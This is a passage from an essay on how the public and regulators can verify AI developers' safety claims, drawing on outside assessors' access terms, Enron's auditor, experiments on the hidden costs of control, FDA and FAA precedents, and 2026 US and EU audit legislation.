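Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in this rule, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But people often ask staff about things the documents leave out, such as a warning that a manager ignored, and there may be no independent evidence of them. Apollo's terms partly address this by letting Apollo disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions (quoted in Mowshowitz,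 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Other researchers object to the assessors' limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An approved employee may answer every question truthfully and still not mention a problem nobody asked about, which an assessor might come across by reading Slack.

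OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. The number of assessors also counts in OpenAI's favour, although the company decides what each one sees.

Anthropic has largely done what Amodei proposed, for one assessor, within five weeks. METR's access excludes model architecture, which is a real gap, but it is otherwise wide, and METR can publish findings the company dislikes. OpenAI has not yet given any of its four assessors what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which companies accepted independent assessment, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still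 keep the pledge. If later phases leave the same limits in place, the pledge will be another promise that a developer quietly dropped.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

The best-known failure of an outside assessor is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. Andersen had excellent access to Enron, which it audited for about 16 years, and its staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Early the next year, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep Enron. Soon afterwards, Andersen took one of its internal specialists, Carl Bass, off Enron matters. He had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Enron had complained about him.

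Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after its large hidden debts and losses came to light. In 2002 a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had practically ceased to exist. Andersen had one of the most valuable reputations in accounting, but the risk of losing it was not enough to make the firm stand up to Enron.

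METR avoids the most obvious part of this problem. Donors fund it, and METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its lines of work in 2026, so anyone judging its independence should also ask whether its donors have a stake in the companies it assesses.

METR also depends on developers for free access to their models, which it needs for its research and engineering as well as its assessments. It carried out 19 of the 22 risk assessments listed on its website in partnership with a company. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An assessor that upset Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore lose the chance to assess that company's models again, much as Andersen could have lost Enron's fees.

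So far this doesn't seem to have happened to METR. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. It helped find flaws at OpenAI in the summer, and OpenAI invited it back in November. These are encouraging signs, but both companies were under heavy public pressure that autumn to accept outside assessment, and dropping the best-known assessor would have looked bad. They may feel freer to drop it when the public is paying less attention.

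Other assessors have different ties. Goodfire is a business, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which led Mowshowitz to compare the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain independent, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators may still be influenced by the possibility of future contracts.

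Developers also choose their own assessors, and would still have this power if the assessors were unpaid. A company can pick an assessor whose methods are unlikely to find the problem, or give a demanding assessor a narrow subject, without having to corrupt either one. Andersen, Enron's auditor, was willing to let someone other than Bass decide whether Enron's accounting was sound, so Enron didn't have to persuade him.

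Employees can make it harder for a company to steer an assessment, because they know where an assessor should look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

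Boise State Public Radio reports OpenAI's defence of the assessment programme but no explanation for the dismissals. The former employees may be angry about how they left, and their worry about the programme doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them for it. Readers need to rely less on Korbak's word for his criticism of the programme, because they can compare Altman's words with the terms Apollo has published. Those terms support Korbak on access to staff.

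Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals may make the assessors' work harder. If Korbak's former colleagues believe he lost his job for being too helpful to outsiders, they will be more careful about what they say. OpenAI will also usually know who has spoken to Apollo, because Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation with someone not on the approved list.

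## Can checking make a company less trustworthy?

An employee who knows that outsiders will read her notes may write them differently. Checking can therefore change the conduct it examines, and may sometimes make it worse. People may work towards whatever the checker measures, do less because they feel distrusted, or stop using judgement that they can't explain to an outsider. Onora O'Neill, a pair of economists and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen have each warned of one of these dangers.

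### Working to the target

O'Neill's *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), which collects excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, criticises the targets and league tables that governments had imposed on British public services. A school ranked by its exam results has reason to choose the exam board with the easiest paper, even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital judged by its waiting lists has reason to start with the operations that shorten them fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. The people who choose these measures know they are poor substitutes for good teaching and good medicine, but use them because they are easy to count. "Perverse incentives are real incentives", O'Neill says, and the public then blames professionals for responding to them.

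Record-keeping also takes time away from the work. O'Neill recalls in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that a midwife told her the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

If a regulator ranked AI developers by how many dangerous requests their models refuse, a developer could climb the ranking by making its model refuse every question that mentions a virus, even a nurse's. Someone who worded a dangerous request cleverly could still get an answer. Anthropic's old pledge to pause gave it a subtler incentive to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Any framework with real consequences gives developers this kind of incentive, but that doesn't show that Anthropic ever acted on it.

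In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that systems of accountability should give the people under scrutiny a reason to behave well and help everyone else decide whom to trust. A system can keep professionals careful without telling the public anything useful. For example, doctors give patients long consent forms, which many sign without understanding. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but O'Neill thinks patients might trust their doctors more if they were given a simpler, honest account of the treatment. League tables are much easier to understand, but only because they rely on assumptions, such as that a top mark means the same in every subject.

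Reports on AI developers can have both faults. METR's full report on the pace of Anthropic's research may well have helped the company manage its risks, but the redacted version gave the public little it could check. A rating such as "low" is easy to read but doesn't show how close the company came to choosing a higher one. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, sees a similar problem when governments use algorithms to make decisions. She argues that making the algorithms transparent is supposed to empower citizens but can leave them dependent on AI experts.

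The weakest part of O'Neill's case is her claim that trust fell as auditing grew. She cites polls that generally reported this fall, but she also thinks polls are poor evidence of whom people trust, since people who tell a pollster that they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. Even if trust did fall, auditors may have lowered it by exposing real misconduct, which would be a success. Her examples of schools and hospitals don't depend on the polls and are harder to dismiss.

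O'Neill would keep auditing but reform it. What she calls "intelligent accountability" would leave institutions some freedom to run themselves and would not require wholly standardised or relentlessly detailed reports. Institutions would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report their conclusions. The public would then get evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that it could use. As an example of such evidence, she gives the shop where she buys her socks. She trusts it because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking socks back without asking questions.

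METR's embedded assessors come close to what O'Neill describes, because they can follow up an odd answer at Anthropic instead of working through a checklist. The public can also use the terms of access as evidence. Few people could check METR's analysis of research speed, but anyone can understand that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and that SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

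### Doing less because someone is in control

Falk and Kosfeld tested whether control makes people less willing to help in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired people in a game for money. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other player, the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to impose a minimum gift, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

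An agent who cared only about money would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if the principal imposed one, so a principal facing such agents should always impose it. Most agents did not behave like this. When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free, but only about 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. When it was 10, they gave about 23 if left free and 17.5 if not. Imposing a minimum of 20 no longer clearly left the principal worse off, because even resentful agents had to give a fair amount. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

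Weak control can be worse than either strong control or none, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose generous agents give 30 points when no minimum is set and 12 when the minimum is 5, while selfish agents give 0 and 5. The principal then loses 18 points on each generous agent and gains 5 on each selfish one, so the minimum helps only if more than 78% of agents are selfish. If the minimum is 20 and everyone gives exactly that, the principal loses 10 points on each generous agent and gains 20 on each selfish one, so the minimum helps if more than a third are selfish. By the same reasoning, a token inspection of an AI developer might offend the staff who would have done more than it required, without making the others do much.

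In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times and added an extension. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually smaller than the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

The reaction also seems to depend on who imposes the control and how well the players know each other. De Chiara's *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* reports that people reacted worse to control by a direct superior than by someone further up. Wiederhold and Riener (2016) had some participants play a cooperative game together before the experiment's control game. As agents, these participants always made more effort than those who hadn't, but control reduced their effort by more. Similarly, an assessor who has shared an office with a developer's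 staff for months might get more help from them than a stranger would, but lose more of it by suddenly demanding signed statements.

The agents in these experiments were all individuals playing for small sums, not companies. An agent who felt insulted could retaliate by giving less, which also saved her money. A company can't feel insulted, and it may lose a lot if somebody catches it neglecting its safety tests. Control in the game makes agents less generous, but a developer that tests carefully only to protect its reputation isn't acting out of generosity, so a greater chance of getting caught should make it more careful.

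The developer's employees are a different matter. A researcher who looks for dangerous abilities that nobody asked her to test for is like the agent who gave 25 points. If a new law lists the tests that every developer must run, her managers may tell her to complete the list and stop there. The public would then lose her extra work, even if she never felt insulted. Commercial competition, which was absent from the game, makes this more likely, because managers with a rival close behind may welcome a legal minimum as a reason to do no more.

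Outsiders can see that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with METR after it criticised them, but they would find it much harder to see whether the companies' researchers had stopped doing more than the rules require.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

O'Neill worried that experts under scrutiny would keep making the same decisions but invent reasons for the public. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks they may make worse decisions.

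Nguyen starts with what experts know but can't easily explain. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is ill, from its colour, movements and eye contact. If she has to justify every decision to people without her training, she can use less of what she knows. He thinks this pressure can affect experts in several ways, which the table lists from least to most intrusive.

| Effect | What the expert does | What it might look like at an AI developer |
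|---|---|---|
| Deception | Decides as before and invents a reason for the public | A team delays a model on a hunch and blames a software fault |
| Limitation | Rules out anything she can't justify publicly | The team drops the delay because no test result supports it |
| Incentivised guidance | Weighs a public measure against her other aims because it brings rewards | Managers trade useful research for a better grade in a safety ranking |
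| Internalised guidance | Makes the public measure her main aim | Staff come to think that a better grade is what safety means |

Nguyen cites research on American law schools that reached the last stage. When a magazine began to rank the schools, administrators at first weighed its rankings against their other aims. Within a decade, most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal. Experts can become attached to a measure even if nobody rewards or punishes them for it, because following a simple score is easier than deciding what matters.

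A bad measure can also make success look like failure. Nguyen describes American government reports that rate other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will convict fewer traffickers and get a lower rating. Counting the incidents that AI developers report would have a similar fault, because a developer with poor monitoring would notice, and therefore report, fewer of them.

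Nguyen's argument complicates the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic could say what test score would have changed its verdict on biological weapons. If Anthropic had fixed a number in advance, outsiders could have held the company to it, but a biologist who thought the model dangerous despite a lower score would have found it harder to stop the release. A developer could keep some of both benefits by letting staff delay a release on a hunch, while requiring reasons that outsiders can examine before a release goes ahead, though some safe models would then come out late.

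Much of the damage comes from having to satisfy the general public, which has neither the training nor the time to assess every field. Specialists can follow reasons that the public can't, so a developer that explains itself to an outside biologist doesn't have to simplify as much. But review by specialists doesn't help anyone who distrusts the whole profession. Nguyen gives the example of a legislator who thinks all philosophy is worthless and won't be reassured when one philosophy department approves of another. Similarly, someone who thinks AI safety researchers as a group misjudge the danger won't be much reassured when METR agrees with Anthropic.

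Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and he thinks surveillance is most justified when those being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and those watching are careful. He also supports transparency where experts know only part of what a decision requires. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime and uses the prediction to recommend a sentence. The developers of such software are experts in machine learning but not necessarily in fairness, and they must decide whether it should consider people's social and economic status. Doing so makes the predictions more accurate, but it is likely to mean longer sentences for poorer people.

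The same distinction applies to an AI developer's researchers. They can reasonably ask outsiders to leave the details of a weapons test to specialists, but they have a much weaker case for deciding how much risk is acceptable without explaining that decision to the people who would bear the risk.

### What staff will write down

O'Neill warned that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth". Employers, for example, may write bland, uninformative references. She presents this as likely but doesn't measure it. Anthropic's August Risk Report may be an example, since its public version understated the acceleration that METR found. If Anthropic expects METR to keep comparing its public reports with its private ones, it can respond by writing franker public reports or blander private ones.

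Developers also have legal reasons to be guarded. California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws on reports the company published voluntarily, so a cautious lawyer at any developer might now advise staff to write less down.

Suppose ten engineers doubt that a safety test works. Eight would say so in a document that only their colleagues read, but only three would if an assessor could read it too. Opening the document to the assessor lets him see three warnings instead of none, but the engineers' managers now see three instead of eight. The public may be less safe as a result if the managers usually act on warnings. If they usually ignore them, the public is probably safer, because the assessor might act on the three he sees.

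Staff can only become so guarded in their notes, because hundreds of people can't build a complicated system together if the notes are vague. Their candour will also depend on who reads the notes and what happens to the people who write them. O'Neill argues that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does, and she points out that patients traditionally confided in doctors who kept their secrets. An assessor could offer similar confidentiality by publishing conclusions without quoting the staff who helped reach them. A developer could also promise not to punish anyone for an awkward note, but a promise may not be enough for staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs.

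### Rules for everyone

People who feel insulted by a check often object to being singled out. Few airline passengers resent walking through a scanner, but a passenger whom a guard pulls out of the queue may well resent it. A law that required every large AI developer to admit assessors would not imply distrust of any particular one.

*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* gives this reply some experimental support. In its game, which involved an investor, a principal and an agent, control limited how far the agent could return the investor's kindness. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and the agent stood to gain from the same outcomes, but those costs were smaller when control took the form of impersonal rules. De Chiara's finding about distant superiors also gives the reply some support, since a legislature is more distant than a manager.

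If a law had required every developer to contain its test agents, OpenAI could not have complained of being singled out, as it did over California's lawsuit. A general rule also eases commercial pressure, because a developer that must spend an extra month on testing loses less ground if its rivals must do the same. A regulator may still want to watch a company more closely after misconduct, but then it has a reason to single that company out.

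General rules prevent the insult but not the other kinds of damage. A badly chosen target distorts every developer's work if it applies to all of them. A rule that has to fit companies with different models and methods may also be more standardised than O'Neill would like. And a rule that stops a biologist from acting on a hunch does that biologist no less harm when it also binds biologists at other companies. A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to admit assessors and let them publish, but letting the assessors decide what to look for.

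## When may a regulator rely on a company's record, and the public on the regulator?

A law that lets assessors into AI companies needs an agency to enforce it. No agency has enough staff to examine everything a company does, so it has to decide which companies to watch closely and which to leave mostly alone, and a company's record is an obvious guide. The public faces a similar decision about the agency, because hardly anyone outside it will read its files.

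### Starting gently and escalating

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a way for regulators to combine persuasion with punishment. The regulator starts by cooperating. If a company breaks a rule, the regulator explains the problem and gives the company a chance to fix it. If the company doesn't fix it, or breaks the rule again, the regulator moves to harsher measures. Once the company has repaired the damage, the regulator goes back to cooperating.

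They draw the options as a pyramid, because the regulator should use those at the bottom most often. In the best-known version, persuasion is at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally loss of the licence. Braithwaite says in *Responsive regulation*, a page on his website, that there is a presumption in favour of trying the lower steps until they fail. The upper steps have an effect even when nobody uses them, because a company that knows the regulator can escalate has a reason to cooperate early. The middle steps matter too, because companies know that a regulator that can only send letters or close a company down will rarely dare to close one.

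This approach suits a regulator that can't tell whether a company obeys because it is cheaper or because it thinks it should. Being friendly at first avoids antagonising companies that think they should obey, and being tough after a breach makes cheating expensive for those that obey to save money.

A regulator has to attach conditions to forgiving a breach. In an invented example, a developer saves $20 million by skipping a safety test, and the fine for a first breach is $10 million. If the regulator forgives the breach after one year without another, the developer can skip the test every other year and gain $10 million each time. If the developer must also give up the $20 million to be forgiven, it loses $10 million each time it is caught. But it still keeps the $20 million when it isn't caught, so cheating is profitable on average unless the regulator catches at least two breaches in three.

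The regulator therefore has to notice breaches early enough to respond. The harm also has to be repairable. A factory that pollutes a stream can pay to clean it up, but no developer could make amends for an epidemic, and escalating afterwards would come too late to protect its victims.

Some breaches by AI developers meet both conditions. xAI published its safety framework six months late. Anyone could see the delay, and the company could end it by publishing, so a regulator could have begun with a letter. But when a developer plans to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator should start much higher up the pyramid, by demanding evidence before the release. Braithwaite's presumption allows this, because a good reason can override a presumption.

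Regulators have found it hard to escalate gradually. Some critics also suspect that officials like the enforcement pyramid partly because it justifies giving them more discretion, which helps the public only if they use it well.

### Approving the company instead of the product

In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to test whether it could assess software companies and then check their products less. The FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, under a legal framework from 1976. It thought the framework suited software badly because companies update their software constantly.

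FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes the pilot and why the agency ended it. A company that showed a strong culture of quality and promised to monitor its products in use would have had a shorter review of each product. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* more bluntly describes this as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

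FDA staff carried out "excellence appraisals", some in person and some remotely, which included reviews of leadership, risk management, testing and how the company controlled changes to its software. They also identified 250 measures of performance, in categories that included complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawals of a faulty update). The staff learned more from measures showing that a company's processes worked over time than from its written procedures alone. AI developers publish a good deal about their procedures but much less evidence that those procedures work over time.

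The agency then tested the appraisals on applications it had already reviewed. Reviewers could use either a simple statement that a company had passed or a detailed report they could study alongside the product. A summary with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The public summary of METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI had this intermediate level of detail. FDA also planned to test the approach on new applications, but every real product still went through the normal review, so no patient's safety depended on the experiment.

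The law got in the way in several places:

- Federal agencies need special approval to put the same questions to ten or more parties, so FDA admitted only nine companies.
- It could formally try the approach only through the approval route for new kinds of device, which left few products to test.
- Any special conditions it set for a participant's product would also have applied to similar products from companies it had never appraised.
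- It could not make participants hand over anything that existing law didn't already require. They volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare.

In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that Congress would have to grant new ones. According to RAPS, at least one expert had warned of this early on.

New powers would not have been enough, because FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It found those reviews particularly valuable for riskier and more novel devices. Even for low-risk devices, it could not yet identify which ones it could safely approve based on an appraisal alone. It did think an appraisal could shorten the product reviews by covering the things that stay the same from one product to the next.

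FDA assumed in the pilot that good processes produce safe software, so its appraisals can't show that the companies with the best processes make the safest products. That may well be true, but a regulator would need evidence for it before relying on appraisals of AI developers. The newest AI models are also more like FDA's novel devices than its routine ones, so an appraisal of the company would help least with them.

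### Letting the company do the checking

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, gives companies a larger role. It lets certain Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, check on its behalf that Boeing's designs meet its rules. This is practical because Boeing's engineers know the company's aircraft better than any official could. Flying also became much safer in the two decades before 2018, while the FAA was delegating work this way.

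On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

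The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this got past the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The staff found that in 2013 an authorized representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, the central problems in both crashes. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate changes.

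Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated without cause, and had judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result outside the company, and no rule required it to.

Several FAA officials gave the committee examples of managers overruling the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. The committee called this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. One party's staff wrote the report, which is a reason for some caution, but in a draft survey of the FAA's own aviation safety staff, many also said that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business aims.

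Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the FAA's rules. That may be true, but it does not show that the rules were adequate.

Fifty years of experience with earlier 737s could not show that MCAS was safe, because earlier 737s had nothing like it. Boeing was also under different pressure, as Airbus was selling a rival aircraft, the A320neo, and Boeing was trying to cut costs and keep to its schedule. A regulator that relies on a company's past conduct needs to notice when the company has a new reason to behave differently.

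The FAA was slow to ground the 737 MAX even after the first crash. It let the plane keep flying for more than four months, and grounded it three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already acted by then.

### Conditions that differ for AI

A regulator of AI developers would be in a weaker position than either agency in most of the respects that matter here.

| Condition | Medical software | Airliners | Advanced AI models |
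|---|---|---|---|
| Can an American agency keep a product off the market? | Yes, for products that need its approval | Yes | No federal agency has to approve a model first |
| Do failures show? | Often, through complaints and records of malfunctions | A crash shows at once, and investigators study its causes | Often not, if a criminal misuses a model or it runs only inside the company |
| Can the company stop the harm? | It can send an update or withdraw one | The regulator can ground the fleet | The developer can switch off a model it hosts, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded |
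| Who says what is safe enough? | FDA, under a law | The FAA, under detailed rules | Mostly the developers, in their own frameworks |

AI models also change faster than aircraft. The FAA had certified thirteen models of the 737 in half a century, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within about three months of each other. If a regulator took a year to appraise a developer, the developer's best model would change several times before the appraisal was finished.

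An AI developer's testers also have no formal duty to a regulator. Boeing's representatives had such a duty, and it wasn't enough. If a government delegated the testing of AI models to developers' employees, it would at least have to let them report directly to the regulator and protect anyone who did.

A developer's good record might still justify a shorter review of how it keeps logs, reports incidents or signs off releases, if the regulator has checked those procedures before and they haven't changed. The regulator can't skip testing a new model for dangerous abilities on the strength of that record, because it concerns other models. A bad record applies more widely, since a developer that has hidden one test result gives the regulator a reason to look harder at all the others.

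### Can the public rely on the regulator?

O'Neill's standards for companies (competence, honesty and reliability) also suit regulators, and a 2026 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs applies them that way. It argues that experience from thousands of dealings makes it rational to trust regulators or to see them as arbitrary, captured or hostile. No AI regulator has had thousands of dealings yet, and ordinary people would not be involved in most of them.

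The 737 MAX shows why it helps to judge a regulator's competence, honesty and reliability separately. The FAA had competent experts, and some of them objected to Boeing's designs, but managers overruled them. Hiring more experts would not have fixed this. The public needed to know that the experts had objected, which depended on the agency's honesty, and that the agency would act on objections when doing so was expensive for Boeing, which depended on its reliability.

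An agency's approvals are weak evidence that the public can rely on it. An agency that has never refused an application may be dealing with excellent companies, or it may not be checking carefully. Refusals, recalls and published disagreements are better evidence, particularly if the company involved was powerful.

#### Capture and borrowed expertise

A regulator can be captured without bribery, because officials spend their working lives with people from the companies they regulate, may hope to work for them later, and can gradually come to see a problem as the companies see it. Responsive regulation depends on close contact, since a regulator that prefers to persuade has to keep talking to the company, and that contact makes capture more likely.

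To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite would let public interest groups see the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and take a company to court if the regulator won't. A company would then have to win over two bodies with different interests. This remedy is also risky, because somebody has to choose the groups, and a company would prefer a friendly one. An advocacy group may also have aims that most of the public doesn't share.

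Even an agency free of regulatory capture may depend on companies for information. FDA's pilot relied on information that nine companies volunteered. An AI regulator would need developers to provide access to unreleased models and explain how their monitoring works, and it would often compete with them for staff. It could use outside assessors, but many of them also rely on developers for access.

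An agency can reduce this dependence if the law lets it demand information, but its staff would still need to know what to demand. Boeing presented MCAS as part of an existing system, which made it sound unremarkable, and an official who had never heard of MCAS could not have asked for the simulator results.

#### Political pressure

Politicians can push a regulator to be too lenient or too harsh. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and make sure that America continues to lead the world in the technology. A body that must both assess the risks and keep America in the lead has a reason to find the risks manageable. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it had the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power.

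One of the Force's four leaders is the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Pentagon buys AI, and Anthropic lost its contract over the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use. If the Force criticised Anthropic or praised a more obliging rival, people would wonder about its motives, though none of this shows that the Force will treat Anthropic unfairly.

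The Oxford post argues that most business law scholars would agree that capture, cronyism and ineptitude have not been bad enough in Britain or the United States to undermine the rule of law. It adds that this confidence is now under pressure, because public trust in institutions has fallen for decades and the American president has capitalised on the distrust in ways that reinforce it.

### Building distrust into institutions

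In a 1998 essay, Braithwaite suggested that societies do not entirely have to choose between trust and suspicion. Trust is valuable, but more trust creates more chances to betray it. He therefore wants societies to build distrust into their institutions, through checks and balances, so that the people who work within them can trust one another in daily life.

An inspector at an AI developer could talk freely with the engineers and usually take their word on small things. But the agency would move her to another company after two years, a second team would re-examine some of her decisions without telling her which, and she couldn't take a job with the developer soon after leaving the agency. The engineers could be open with her because a single misunderstanding wouldn't decide the outcome, and the public could rely on her findings without knowing anything about her character.

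The same idea suggests letting experts at the FAA publish an objection whenever a manager overrules them. Managers would then need a reason they could defend in public. Most days nobody would use the rule, and experts and managers could work as usual.

It is less clear that distrust will stay in the institutions, because engineers might be as guarded with an inspector as they are in notes that outsiders can read. Braithwaite's idea probably works best if the second team checks the inspector's decisions, such as whether she was right to approve a test, but doesn't read her notes of what people told her.

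Checks and balances also do little if every part of the system answers to the same person. A president who can dismiss the inspector, the second team and the head of the agency doesn't need to capture any of them. So at least one checker should be outside his control, such as a court, a state government or a regulator in another country.

### From the company's word to the regulator's own tests

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the one-page document creates no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that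 receives reports from both and oversees repairs.

As in Braithwaite's design, each layer checks the one below, but all four layers depend on the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring note that meetings between the companies could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

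Other arrangements, in force or proposed, rely less on the companies. The table runs from those closest to trust to those closest to verification.

| Arrangement | Status in autumn 2026 | What it adds to the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed in September; voluntary | An outside auditor, without a common standard |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in October | A process for validating AI auditors |
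| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; annual audits start in 2028 | An audit that developers can't decline |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Compulsory audits by organisations that the government licenses |
| EU's AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | A regulator that can demand documents, test models itself and impose fines |

California's law provides for validating auditors, which helps people tell good ones from bad ones but does not by itself require developers to hire one. Illinois's law requires audits, but the first is more than a year away, a long time in this industry.

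Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and Representative Lori Trahan is also among its sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, says the bill would hold developers and auditors to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government would license competing auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor's work proved inadequate in practice.

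Revoking licences is a good way to remove auditors who miss common problems. It works less well for catastrophes, because an auditor could be careless for years before one happened. Fathom strongly supports the bill but also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the bill has the base and top of an enforcement pyramid but needs more steps in between.

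CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but has not endorsed everything in the bill. This is a better sign than another voluntary promise, because OpenAI could not withdraw from a law when it became inconvenient. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI still supported the requirement after Congress had decided what auditors could see and publish.

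The bill might also weaken protection. Its sponsors want uniform national standards so that developers don't face differing state laws, but those standards could displace Illinois's audits. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that also included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The coalition asked for government-set standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Braithwaite's reasoning supports the last request, because states could then check a federal regulator that failed to act.

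The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be up to $1.5 billion, which is enough to matter. But the Commission has held these powers only since August, so nobody can yet judge it by how it treated a developer that resisted. It also has to build the expertise to use them, and it may face pressure from the American government when it uses them against American companies.

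## How much checking should a given claim get?

A regulator that can demand documents and test models, a bank choosing a chatbot, and a rival wondering whether a competitor has stopped training all have to decide which claims are worth checking. Every check takes effort, but it helps only if the claim is false and the check exposes it. The figures below are invented unless they are attributed to a named source.

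Let p be the probability that a claim is true, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, q the chance that a check would expose a false claim, and c the cost of the check. Someone who acts without checking expects to lose (1 − p) × L. Someone who checks first pays c and still loses L if the claim is false and the check misses it, an expected cost of c + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L. The second amount is smaller, so checking pays, when

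(1 − p) × q × L > c.

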